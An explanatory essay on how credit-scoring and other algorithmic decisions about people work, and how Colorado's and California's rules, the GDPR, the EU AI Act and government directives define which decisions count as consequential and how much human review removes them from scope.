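# Consequential algorithmic decisions: what counts as one, why they get extra oversight, and how firms can make them checkable

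## How an algorithm comes to decide about a person

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or helps to make. Banks use such systems to approve loans, employers to shortlist job applicants, and insurers to assess claims. Many algorithmic decisions, such as which song to play next, matter very little. A decision is consequential when it has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone's access to work, credit, housing, care or another important good. Statutes often use the term "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT). *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of a state act, applies the term even to scores and rankings that only guide a human.

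People disagree about how much extra oversight these decisions need and how outsiders could check that a firm decides the way it claims to. The answers to both questions depend on how the algorithms work. Loan applications are a good example because lenders have scored applicants for decades and their regulators have documented how scoring works.

### From past loans to a score

The deployer is the firm that uses a system to decide about people, here the lender. The developer is the firm that builds the system. That may be the lender itself or an outside company such as Fair Isaac, which designed the FICO score that many American lenders use. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. (Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* uses the word "consumer" for this person, even when she is applying for a job.)

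The developer first has to choose what to predict. Creditworthiness isn't recorded directly, so the developer substitutes an event that is. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes the usual choices in *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter for its credit-card examiners. For a lender with low-risk customers, a "bad" account is typically one with payments 90 days or more late, a history of late payment, an adverse public record such as a bankruptcy, or a debt that the bank has written off. Banks differ on the definition, and the choice matters because someone who falls 100 days behind and then repays the whole debt with interest can count as bad, even though the lender may have made money on the loan.

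Developers next collect past cases. The FDIC gives the normal minimum as 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. For general-purpose credit scores, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), developers typically observe the same people at two dates, 18 to 24 months apart. The earlier date supplies the facts that a lender could have known, and the months that follow supply the outcome. Rejected applicants have no outcome because they never got the loan, so developers make assumptions about how they would have behaved, which the industry calls reject inference. The alternative would be to lend to people the bank would otherwise refuse, just to improve the model, and the FDIC considers that too expensive.

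Training a model means deriving from these cases a rule for weighing the facts about a new applicant. In a traditional scorecard the rule is a table of points. The developer starts with perhaps hundreds of characteristics and, in a typical model, keeps eight to fifteen. For each characteristic the developer defines ranges: the share of available credit that someone has already used might be below 50 percent, between 50 and 90 percent, or above 90 percent. Each range carries a number of points, and the applicant's score is the sum. The usual statistical method, logistic regression, fits the weights to the logarithm of the odds of repayment:

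log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability that the applicant repays, each x records whether she falls in a given range, and each b is the weight that best fits the past cases. If p is 80 percent, the odds of repayment are 4 to 1. The developer then converts the result to a scale that is easier to read, such as the 300 to 850 of the common FICO score, without changing the applicants' ranking. Before the lender uses the model, someone who was not involved in designing it should test it, often on past accounts that the developer held back from training.

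Machine learning can replace the table of points with a rule that is much harder to read. The designers usually still choose which facts go in and which categories come out, but a learning algorithm generates the function in between (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, 2018). An outsider who reads the program's source code can therefore see the learning method, but not the decision rule that it produced from the data (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, *Accountable Algorithms*, 2017).

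### From a score to a decision

A credit score mostly ranks people. To read it as a probability, a lender has to compare it with the lender's own experience. At the same score, a credit bureau's chart may show 1 in 20 accounts going bad while a particular bank sees 5 in 20. Somebody then has to pick a cut-off, the value at which the outcome changes. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on machine learning and fairness, describes this process using a score r(x), computed from the facts x about a person, and a threshold t. If a high score means a person is likely to repay, the lender approves when r(x) is above t and refuses otherwise.

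The deployer sets the cut-off. The Federal Reserve found no universal threshold of acceptable risk; each lender chooses its own according to its business strategy. Some lenders set two cut-offs and send applicants who fall between them to a loan officer.

Then a person or a program acts on the model's output. Scantamburlo and colleagues separate the output of a classifier from the consequential decision, which a human usually makes after consulting it. In lending, the amount of human involvement between the two varies a lot. A program can send a refusal within seconds, or a loan officer can read the file and go against the cut-off, which lenders call an override. The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off at all. Martin (2019), in *Designing Ethical Algorithms*, places systems along a continuum from human judgment with some technical help to full automation,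 and treats the developer's choice of a point on it as a moral choice about who does what. Finally, the approved applicant repays or fails to, and her record becomes data for the next version of the model. Developers of general-purpose credit scores typically re-estimate them every couple of years.

This sequence predates most of the worry about it. Large retail stores and finance companies began scoring credit applicants in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest American banks and card issuers were doing so with models built from their own customers' records. Scores based on credit-bureau files, which any lender could buy, arrived in the late 1980s, and scoring spread through mortgage lending in the 1990s. In 2018, Scantamburlo and colleagues wrote that software often screens job applications before a recruiter sees them. A firm can now also ask a general-purpose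 language model to rank applicants, using a written instruction instead of a table of points. Someone still has to define a good applicant and decide how far down the ranking to go. But the firm may never have tested the model against its own past cases, and without that test it has no measured link between a high rank and a good hire.

### Two cut-offs, two kinds of error

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a loan, of whom 8,000 would repay and 2,000 would not. These numbers are invented, and no lender can know in advance who will repay. The lender is considering two cut-offs, A and a stricter one, B.

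| | Cut-off A | Cut-off B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals of people who would repay | 7,200 | 6,400 |
| Refusals of people who would repay (wrongful refusals) | 800 | 1,600 |
| Approvals of people who would not repay (wrongful approvals) | 600 | 300 |
| Refusals of people who would not repay | 1,400 | 1,700 |

A lender makes a wrongful approval when it lends to someone who does not repay, and a wrongful refusal when it turns down someone who would have repaid. "Wrongful" here means only that the outcome was mistaken; the lender may have followed its own rule exactly. Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives, but which is which depends on whether the model is built to identify good borrowers or bad ones, so the plain names are less likely to confuse.

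Moving the cut-off from A to B spares the lender 300 bad loans but turns away another 800 people who would have repaid. Some trade-off like this is unavoidable whenever the scores of good and bad borrowers overlap. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, shows this with a simulated lender whose cut-off the reader can move. Which cut-off is better depends on how much harm each error does, and to whom.

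The rate of mistaken refusals also depends on which group one divides by. Cut-off A refuses 10 percent of the people who would repay, and the stricter cut-off B refuses 20 percent. Of the people A refuses, 36 percent (800 of 2,200) would have repaid, compared with 48 percent (1,600 of 3,300) of those B refuses.

### What each party can see

Under A, the lender makes 7,800 loans, and 600 of them, or 7.7 percent, go bad. Under B, it makes 6,700 loans, and 4.5 percent go bad. The lender will see the lower default rate but not the 800 extra wrongful refusals, because people who are refused a loan cannot show that they would have repaid it. Reject inference can estimate the number of wrongful refusals, but the estimate rests on assumptions that the lender's own repayment records cannot confirm.

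The lender may also not know fully how the model works. The FDIC notes that vendors are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas, assumptions or program code with the banks that buy their models, and typically provide independent validation reports instead. The vendor knows the training data and the weights, but the lender decides on the cut-off and the overrides, and may not tell the vendor about either. The credit bureaus supply the records but do not make the credit decision.

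More recent work on AI supply chains describes the same gap more generally. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), knowledge of risks stays with individual firms along the chain, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, and some risks arise only when the firms' components interact, so no single firm could have spotted them beforehand. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adds that firms may accept responsibility only for the components they directly control. With language models, each firm in the chain can also add its own system prompt, a standing instruction to the model. *Position is Power* (2025) observes that each firm can see only the prompts it wrote, although other firms' prompts may significantly change how the model behaves.

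The decision subject sees the least of this process. She knows what she put on the form and what answer she got, and in the United States she can get a copy of her credit report. She may not know that software had any part in the decision. Most importantly, she cannot see what happened to the other 9,999 applicants, so she cannot tell whether the lender applied the same rule to her as to them. Publishing the rule would not settle this because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, people can still wonder whether the disclosed rule was the one used in their own case.

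A stakeholder here is anyone whom the decision affects or who is entitled to examine it: the applicant, the loan officers who work with the scores, regulators, auditors, courts, and investors who buy securities backed by the loans. Their access depends on their powers. A bank examiner can compare late-payment rates across score ranges and read the bank's validation files, though the FDIC leaves the validation itself to the bank. Journalists usually have to work without internal access. *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Diakopoulos, 2016) describes their method as sampling an algorithm's inputs and outputs to work out its influence, mistakes or biases.

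### What a firm could guarantee

An integrity guarantee is a design feature that lets someone outside the firm check a stated property of its decisions, or that exposes a breach. The phrase is a working label, not a settled term in law or computer science. Banks already test their models for what the FDIC calls "integrity, reliability, and accuracy", but they arrange those tests for their own management. The nearest idea in the research literature is what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that a firm announced a set of rules and applied them consistently in every case. They argue that engineers can build a system that proves this to overseers and the public.

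The phrase "stated property" is important to the definition because a firm can make several quite different claims about its decisions, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

A lender that holds all 10,000 applicants to cut-off B applies the same rule to everyone but still wrongly refuses 1,600 of them. If a manager quietly approves a cousin who falls below the cut-off, the lender can no longer truthfully claim to have applied the same rule to everyone, though its error rates will hardly change.

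The claim that no forbidden factor entered the decision is about inputs. US rules bar lenders from using race, religion, sex or marital status, among other things, in a credit score. A decision can break such a rule even when its prediction is right. Martin distinguishes mistakes of category, such as a wrongful refusal, from mistakes of process, where the decision relies on something it should not have considered. Her example is a public housing decision that takes account of the applicant's father's undergraduate degree. Kroll and colleagues think their techniques can show that a decision did not use a particular attribute, such as race in a credit decision. This assurance is limited because many innocuous facts, each only slightly correlated with race or sex, can together predict it well. *Classification* shows that a model trained without the sensitive attribute may then end up essentially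 the same as one trained with it.

An error rate describes results, and a lender can measure only part of it directly. It can count wrongful approvals once the loans have run long enough, but it has to estimate wrongful refusals. Either figure applies to next year's applicants only if they resemble the people on whom the lender measured it, and a recession or a move into a new market can easily make them different.

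Finally, the firm can claim that a refused applicant has a real chance to appeal. Appeals come after the score, and a lender could meet the other three claims without offering one. It could also offer an appeal form but never change an outcome, so an outsider would need to know at least who reviews the case, whether that person can reverse the decision, and how often reversals happen. Appeals also benefit the lender, because each successful one turns a refusal into a loan and lets the lender find out whether that applicant repays.

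## Which decisions the law counts as consequential

Checking a lender's claims about its decisions costs money, and few people would want to pay for the same checks on software that picks songs for a playlist. Legislators therefore have to define which decisions should be checked. Most definitions combine a list of domains, such as lending, work and housing, with a test of how serious the decision's effect is. The list alone would cover many trivial decisions, such as which clerk a bank's software assigns to answer a phone call.

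The EU's data-protection law defines consequential decisions by their effects and doesn't list them. The EU's AI Act relies mostly on a list, while Colorado's statute uses a list and adds parts of an effect test.

### Colorado's seven domains

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 covers seven domains: education, employment, buying or renting a home in Colorado, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. A decision about a person, whether an approval or a refusal, is consequential if it relates to the provision of something in these domains, or to the person's access to it, eligibility for it, selection for it or compensation for it.

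The 2024 act that this one replaced covered only decisions with a "material legal or similarly significant effect". The new act omits that phrase, but a decision's seriousness still matters under a clause about prices and an exclusion for low-stakes decisions.

Under the pricing clause, a decision about a differentiated price or other material terms is consequential if it is reasonably likely to materially limit, delay, effectively deny or fundamentally alter the person's access. Suppose a lender offers three-year loans of $10,000. The borrower pays $313 a month at 8 percent a year, $323 at 10 percent, and $425 at 30 percent. The extra $10 a month at 10 percent probably won't change anyone's access to credit, but the extra $110 or so at 30 percent could effectively deny access to someone on a low income by making the loan unaffordable. The statute sets no numerical threshold between the two.

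The narrower reading of the pricing clause, that a price counts only when it threatens access, seems safer. A loan offer at any price relates to the provision of a loan, so the list arguably covers every price already. But that reading would make the pricing clause redundant, and courts usually avoid such readings. Under the narrower reading, the lender's underlying decision to approve the loan would still be consequential.

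The same issue matters after the decision, because the lender owes the borrower an explanation only if the outcome was adverse. A price counts as adverse if the terms are materially worse than those the lender offered to "similarly situated consumers" and are likely to affect access in the same way. The borrower cannot see what the lender offered others, so she depends on the lender to make the comparison.

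The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* seemed to set a fairly low threshold for what counts as consequential. In one example, a landlord asks for two months' rent as a deposit instead of one because a model scored the tenant 82 out of 100 for likely property damage. The draft treats the larger deposit as an adverse outcome, though it doesn't suggest that the tenant nearly lost the apartment. But this example comes from the draft, and the department adopted its final rules in November.

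Some of the act's exclusions are conditional. Routine scheduling, classroom personalization and customer-service triage are excluded only if they do not materially influence eligibility, pay, price or access. Advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search, content moderation, fraud prevention and controls against money laundering are excluded unconditionally. A bank may therefore have to explain why it closed a customer's account because of a poor risk score, but may not have to explain why it froze the account because of a fraud model, even though either decision can leave the customer unable to pay her rent.

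Other provisions narrow the list further by exempting particular firms. As a result, the companies that make most of the decisions in insurance and health care answer mainly to other laws, even though both domains are on the list. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate statute on insurers' algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Most of the act does not apply to organizations that federal health-privacy law covers, which include health plans and most hospitals, except when they make employment decisions. A health-care provider gets this exemption only if it operates from within Colorado. A hospital that uses a covered system to decide who qualifies for financial assistance still has to disclose the system's role.

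The employment category is also narrow. It covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which seems to leave out a delivery driver who works for an app as an independent contractor. But the act protects more people than the word "consumer" suggests. As Mondaq's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* notes, it covers anyone a firm evaluates for a job or other opportunity in Colorado, even if they live elsewhere.

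### How Colorado arrived at this act

Colorado was the first state to pass a broad law on discrimination by high-stakes automated systems. When Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024, he warned of "a complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to improve the law before it took effect. A task force failed to agree on changes. At a special session in August 2025, the Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, cut his rewrite down to a single provision that delayed the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Colorado Politics' *Advocates say delay of Colorado AI regulations offers breathing room* (2025) describes this as the parties' second failure to reach a deal.

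On 9 April 2026, before the new date arrived, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to stop the law on constitutional grounds. The US Department of Justice filed a complaint on 24 April, alleging that the law forced companies to speak and to take account of race and sex. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* reports that on 27 April a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general to suspend enforcement. Legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 act never applied to any decision.

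The replacement dropped much of what made the first act demanding. That act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run risk-management programs, assess each system's impact every year and take care to avoid discrimination. The remaining duties are mostly to tell people about the system and to offer them correction and review. Developers and deployers can still be liable under older anti-discrimination law.

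The Department of Law adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, and they become final 20 days after publication, according to the National Law Review. The replacement act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general can't enforce it yet because the April agreement also covers it. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court for an injunction, or until 17 December counting from 19 November. If it does, the attorney general has to wait until 14 days after the court rules. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reported no filing as of 27 November and cautioned that xAI might not file at all.

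Accounts of the order differ on whether it permanently shields companies from enforcement over early violations. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) describes a bar on enforcement against any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the ruling, which suggests that the attorney general could never pursue those violations. Mondaq describes only a delay in starting enforcement. Neither explains what happens to the bar if xAI lets its deadline pass.

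Whichever account of the order is right, a lender could owe an applicant an explanation in January 2027 under a law that nobody can yet enforce, because the act gives enforcement to the attorney general alone and creates no new right for individuals to sue. The court has not decided whether the act is constitutional. A proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also suggests that federal law may override even the reduced version of the act, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That's Not Enough*.

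### California's narrower outcomes

California's regulations on automated decisions also start to apply on 1 January 2027. They cover "significant decisions", a term that *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares with Colorado's. Both states cover lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. Colorado adds insurance, essential government services and public benefits.

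The states also differ in which outcomes count within a shared domain. California covers only the "provision or denial" of a service, while Colorado's wording is broader, covering access, eligibility, selection and material terms. If a university halved a student's scholarship, Colorado's draft rules would treat the cut as an adverse outcome. In California, it would be open to argument whether the university had denied her an educational opportunity or only made it more expensive.

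California's regulation names independent contracting alongside employment, so it is broader than Colorado's law on this point and may protect the delivery driver whom Colorado's wording seems to miss. But it covers a business only if the business has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no size threshold and includes nonprofits.

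### An effect test in data-protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and produce legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. The article doesn't list domains, but the regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

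"Similarly significantly" is vague, and in 2018 the EU's data-protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, tried to clarify it. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal rights or status, such as by cancelling a contract or denying a social benefit. It has a similarly significant effect if it could seriously affect a person's circumstances, behavior or choices, have a prolonged or permanent effect on them, or, at the extreme, lead to their exclusion or to discrimination. The authorities named credit, health services, jobs and university admission as likely cases. Their list is close to the American ones, but it only gives examples, so other decisions can qualify too.

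The United Kingdom kept this test when it rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which defines a "significant decision" as one with a legal or similarly significant effect. The act relaxed the restrictions on many such decisions but did not narrow the effects that qualify. It also lets a minister declare by regulation that a kind of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect, so Britain could build up a list over time while keeping the general test.

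Two EU amending packages, both called digital omnibuses, have caused some confusion about whether Article 22 has changed. The omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, amends the AI Act but not Article 22. The omnibus on data, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which firms may decide by automated means alone, but would keep the test of legal or similarly significant effect.

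### The AI Act's list of purposes

The EU's AI Act regulates systems rather than the decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. Annex III of the act lists uses that make a system "high-risk" in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Under essential services, for example, it includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, or determine eligibility for public benefits.

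The list in Annex III differs from the American ones. It has no item for choosing private tenants, although a landlord's credit check may fall under the item on creditworthiness. It also omits car and home insurance. Its employment item, however, covers self-employed workers as well as employees, and it includes allocating tasks based on a worker's behavior or traits.

The AI Act uses an effect test to grant exemptions. A system with a listed purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, health or performance at work. Since most scoring of applicants is profiling, systems that score applicants will rarely qualify.

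Classifying a system by its purpose lets a developer know before the first sale that a credit-scoring system is high-risk, whereas the effect on a borrower becomes clear only when a lender uses the score. The classification has little practical effect yet, because the AI omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

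### Governments' rules for their own decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making grades decisions by their impact, while most laws only sort them into two groups. It binds federal departments, not banks or private employers. A department fills in a questionnaire about a planned system, and the resulting score puts the system at one of four impact levels. The directive considers effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment. These effects are typically reversible and brief at Level I, likely to be reversible and short-term at Level II, ongoing and hard to reverse at Level III, and irreversible and perpetual at Level IV. The safeguards increase with the level. At the top two levels, for instance, a human has to make the final decision.

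The US government's category for its own agencies is "high-impact AI", defined in an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees the agencies. The category covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to housing, credit, insurance and employment. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting why a particular system does not meet the definition.

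### Six decisions under four laws

The table shows how the four laws that cover private firms in the United States and the EU apply to six decisions. In each example, the firm is large enough for California's regulations to apply, and software makes the decision alone, except that a manager reads the résumé ranking and chooses whom to interview. The entries are interpretations of the laws' texts, because no court has applied the two American laws and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect.

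| Decision | Colorado | California | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act, Annex III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Higher loan price | If it is likely to limit access | No, if the system sets only the price | If the price amounts to exclusion | Yes, if the price follows from a credit assessment |
| Loan advertisement | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Résumé ranking | Yes | No, if the manager properly reviews it | No, if the manager really decides | Yes |
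| Removed video | No | No | Possibly, if a livelihood depends on it | No |
| Playlist | No | No | No | No |

All four laws cover the loan refusal, but they differ on the higher price. California's regulations apply to the decision to provide or deny credit, so they cover a system that both approves the loan and sets its rate. A separate system that only sets the rate appears not to be covered. Under Colorado's act and Article 22, coverage depends on how the price affects the borrower. The Article 29 Working Party gave prohibitively high prices as an example of a significant effect, which is close to Colorado's idea of effective denial.

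Whether the AI Act treats a system as high-risk depends on what the system is for. A system that assesses creditworthiness is high-risk even if it changes the interest rate by only half a percentage point. A system that estimates the highest rate a borrower would accept does not assess creditworthiness, and Annex III explicitly covers pricing only in life and health insurance. The Act may therefore miss systems that set rates to exploit borrowers, even though it covers those that set rates according to credit risk.

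Advertisements are harder to classify than the table suggests. Someone who never sees a loan offer cannot apply for it, and the lender's records will show no refusal. Colorado and California explicitly exclude advertising. The Working Party thought that most targeted advertising would also fall outside Article 22, but made an exception for advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, such as repeatedly showing high-interest loans to someone in financial trouble. Annex III includes targeted job advertisements but not targeted loan advertisements, although the argument about unseen offers applies to both.

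All four laws treat hiring as serious, but they disagree about the résumé ranking because they differ on how much a human must contribute before a decision no longer counts as automated. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) considers an employer with several hundred applications whose manager looks at an AI ranking and mainly interviews the people at the top. It concludes that the ranking may bring the employer under Colorado's act even though the manager makes the final choice. California and the GDPR would give the manager's role more weight, but a manager who reads only the top twenty résumés has not reviewed the other applicants.

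The removed video is the clearest example of what a list of covered decisions can miss. Losing a video is a nuisance for most people, but for someone who earns her living from a channel it can be like losing a job. A general effect test can account for that difference. Colorado excludes content moderation whatever the consequences. The EU deals with removals mainly through the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give reasons and handle complaints, so uploaders there have some protection even though the AI Act's list does not include removals.

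No law in the table covers the playlist. These definitions protect the person a decision is about, which here is the listener, not a musician who might lose income because the software leaves out their song.

### Lists against a general test

A general test would drop the list of domains and judge any decision by how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the person had alternatives. Canada's levels come close to this, though the directive includes less about alternatives. The argument for such a test is that lists leave people out, including the uploader, the customer with the frozen account, the delivery driver in Colorado, and people who need a lawyer. Colorado's 2024 act covered legal services, but its 2026 act does not. Software that rations a legal-aid office's time is therefore now outside the list, though its decisions are as severe as they were in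 2024 and the person it turns away may be about to lose her home.

Outsiders can apply a list more easily than a general test. A loan applicant and a regulator can both tell that a decision is about a loan, without asking the bank whether it is serious. A general test usually leaves that judgment to the organization making the decision, which would rather avoid the extra duties. For example, Canadian departments fill in their own questionnaires, and American agencies can rebut the presumption about their own systems.

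Even an honest firm would find the general test hard to apply. A refusal of a $500 loan may be trivial for one applicant and lead to eviction for another, and the lender often can't tell the two apart. It is even harder for the lender to judge whether an applicant has alternatives, because that depends on what other lenders do. If they all use the same credit score with similar cut-offs, an applicant refused by one may have nowhere else to borrow, and no single lender would know this from its own records.

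But lists are less predictable than their supporters hope. Colorado's act uses the term "financial or lending service" without defining it. The August draft of the rules mentioned credit, transfers of funds, bank accounts, check cashing and installment plans. The National Law Review noted that the rules the department adopted in November also expressly include loan servicing and debt collection. A debt collector that uses software to choose who gets a repayment plan could have argued in September that the act did not apply to it, but by late November it had about six weeks to prepare.

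That change also suggests that the general test would work better as a guide for whoever maintains the list. The AI Act already does something similar. When the European Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it has to weigh, among other things, how intense the harm could be, how far people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out, and how easily anyone could correct or reverse the outcome. These are nearly the same three considerations as in the general test, but the Commission applies them once for a whole kind of decision, and firms then have a list to follow.

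However, the Commission can use this power only within the eight existing areas. It could add another kind of decision about workers, but a new area would need new legislation. Anyone harmed by a new kind of system in the meantime would have to rely on a general test such as Article 22, which applies only to solely automated decisions.

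## How much influence makes the decision the algorithm's

A lender's software can refuse an applicant outright, or it can give her a low score that leads a loan officer to refuse her. She doesn't get the loan either way, but some laws protect her only if the software made the decision alone. A law on automated decisions therefore needs to specify how much the algorithm must contribute, as well as how serious the decision must be.

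The GDPR's Article 22 applies only to decisions "based solely" on automated processing. California's regulations apply when a system replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and Colorado's act applies when a system's output "materially influences" the outcome. As written, Article 22 has the hardest threshold to meet and Colorado's act has the easiest, though a European court has interpreted "solely" more broadly than the word suggests.

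### "Solely" in the GDPR

Under the Article 29 Working Party's 2018 guidelines, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data. A firm therefore can't escape the article by paying someone to click "confirm" on every refusal, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case against Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part little more than symbolic. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

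A decision is harder to classify when a loan officer has real authority but almost always follows the score. The EU's Court of Justice considered this situation in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. She asked the bureau how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

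The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The calculation was plainly automated, and it had a serious effect because, according to the German court's findings, a low score led to a refusal in almost every case.

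The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which doesn't know how the bureau weighs its data. The bureau, which does know, wouldn't have to explain anything to her. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on the firm that has the information. It also means the bureau needs one of Article 22's three justifications for producing the score: necessity for a contract, authorization by law, or the person's explicit consent.

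The court didn't define "strongly". A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score meets the test, but the court didn't say whether one that refuses, for example, 60 percent of them does. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one firm both calculates the score and makes the decision. The gap that worried the court is smaller in that case, because the firm can explain its own score, but the broad reading of "decision" would still apply.

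### "Substantially replace" in California

Under California's regulations, a system substantially replaces human decision-making if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026) gives the three conditions that a human reviewer must meet for her involvement to count:

- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
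- She reviews and analyzes the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If she meets all three, the system no longer qualifies as automated decision-making technology for that decision, and the regulations don't apply to it.

California's three conditions resemble the Working Party's, but the state has no counterpart to the SCHUFA ruling. As the conditions are worded, a reviewer who meets all three and agrees with the score every time still counts as human involvement. A regulator might doubt that she is analyzing anything, but would have to show that she isn't.

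California's test requires a reviewer to understand the algorithm's output, so even a thorough reviewer can arguably fail it. Suppose a manager glances at a ranking without knowing what it measures, then spends a week interviewing every applicant. She has done more independent work than most reviewers, but she can't interpret the output. The firm could answer that it didn't use the ranking to make the decision at all, but it would then have to explain why she had it.

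### "Materially influence" in Colorado

Colorado's statutory test requires the output to be more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision and to affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people or by limiting the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count, according to *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (Mondaq, 2026).

Colorado's act covers far more than California's rule. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, called Colorado's threshold "significantly lower" and urged the state to tighten it. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that the act has no general exception for human review. The act still applies if an output counted for more than a trivial amount in the decision, even when a reviewer reads every output first.

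The statute doesn't specify how to establish that. The November 2026 rules address this with a rebuttable presumption, which treats something as true until the other side produces enough evidence against it. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text and its hiring example.

The presumption of material influence applies when the system has produced an output about a person, such as a rank, score, classification or recommendation, and the deployer has reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Nobody has to show that the output persuaded the reviewer. According to Barnes & Thornburg, an output also materially influences a decision if the deployer uses it to filter or organize the information that the decision-maker sees, or lets it make the decision without meaningful human involvement.

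Once the presumption applies, the deployer has to produce evidence about the person who decided. It can show that she independently reviewed substantial information besides the output, had the time she reasonably needed, and had the authority and expertise to conduct her own review. Evidence that she decided against the output also helps. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, warns that "a human made the final call" does not rebut the presumption by itself.

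If the rebuttal succeeds, the output was a trivial factor and the act's duties don't apply to that decision. Otherwise, the firm must give the applicant the disclosures and rights the act requires. The presumption has no bearing on whether the firm discriminated.

### How the presumption changed between August and November

The Colorado Department of Law left "materially influence" out of its August definitions and asked the public to choose between two standards. According to National Law Review (2026), both standards presumed influence if three conditions were met: the algorithm's output concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw the output or it filtered what she saw, and the output was consistent with the outcome. The standards differed on what made a factor trivial and on how a firm could prove that a factor was trivial.

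Standard 1 exempted a factor only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Any factor with a greater impact counted, even if other factors mattered more. A firm could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded her own judgment before seeing the output, had never seen it, or had decided contrary to it. It could also point to some other decisive factor that it had documented beforehand and applied consistently.

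Standard 2 exempted any factor that was not substantial. An output that mattered somewhat could still be exempt if independent factors played a "significantly larger role". In that case, the firm had to show that someone with suitable authority and understanding had independently reviewed substantial other information, and that the outcome was consistent with that information.

The choice of standard matters most for a manager who reads the ranking first and then investigates carefully. Under Standard 1, she has little evidence that the decision was her own, because she saw the ranking before forming a judgment and then agreed with it. Under Standard 2, her interview notes might be enough. According to Byte Back (2026), Standard 2 would make it easier, given how firms work today, to argue that a tool falls outside the act.

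The October draft adopted Standard 2 but also took some kinds of evidence from Standard 1, such as a threshold that the firm applied consistently. Mondaq (2026) lists two other considerations that could count against a firm: whether internal materials direct staff to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the system processes data that the decision-maker could not reasonably review or replicate herself. The second would apply to many systems that draw on thousands of facts about a person. Mondaq's *Revised Draft Rules For The Colorado ADMT Act And Conversational AI Act* (2026) describes the result as closer to California's standard, apart from the presumption.

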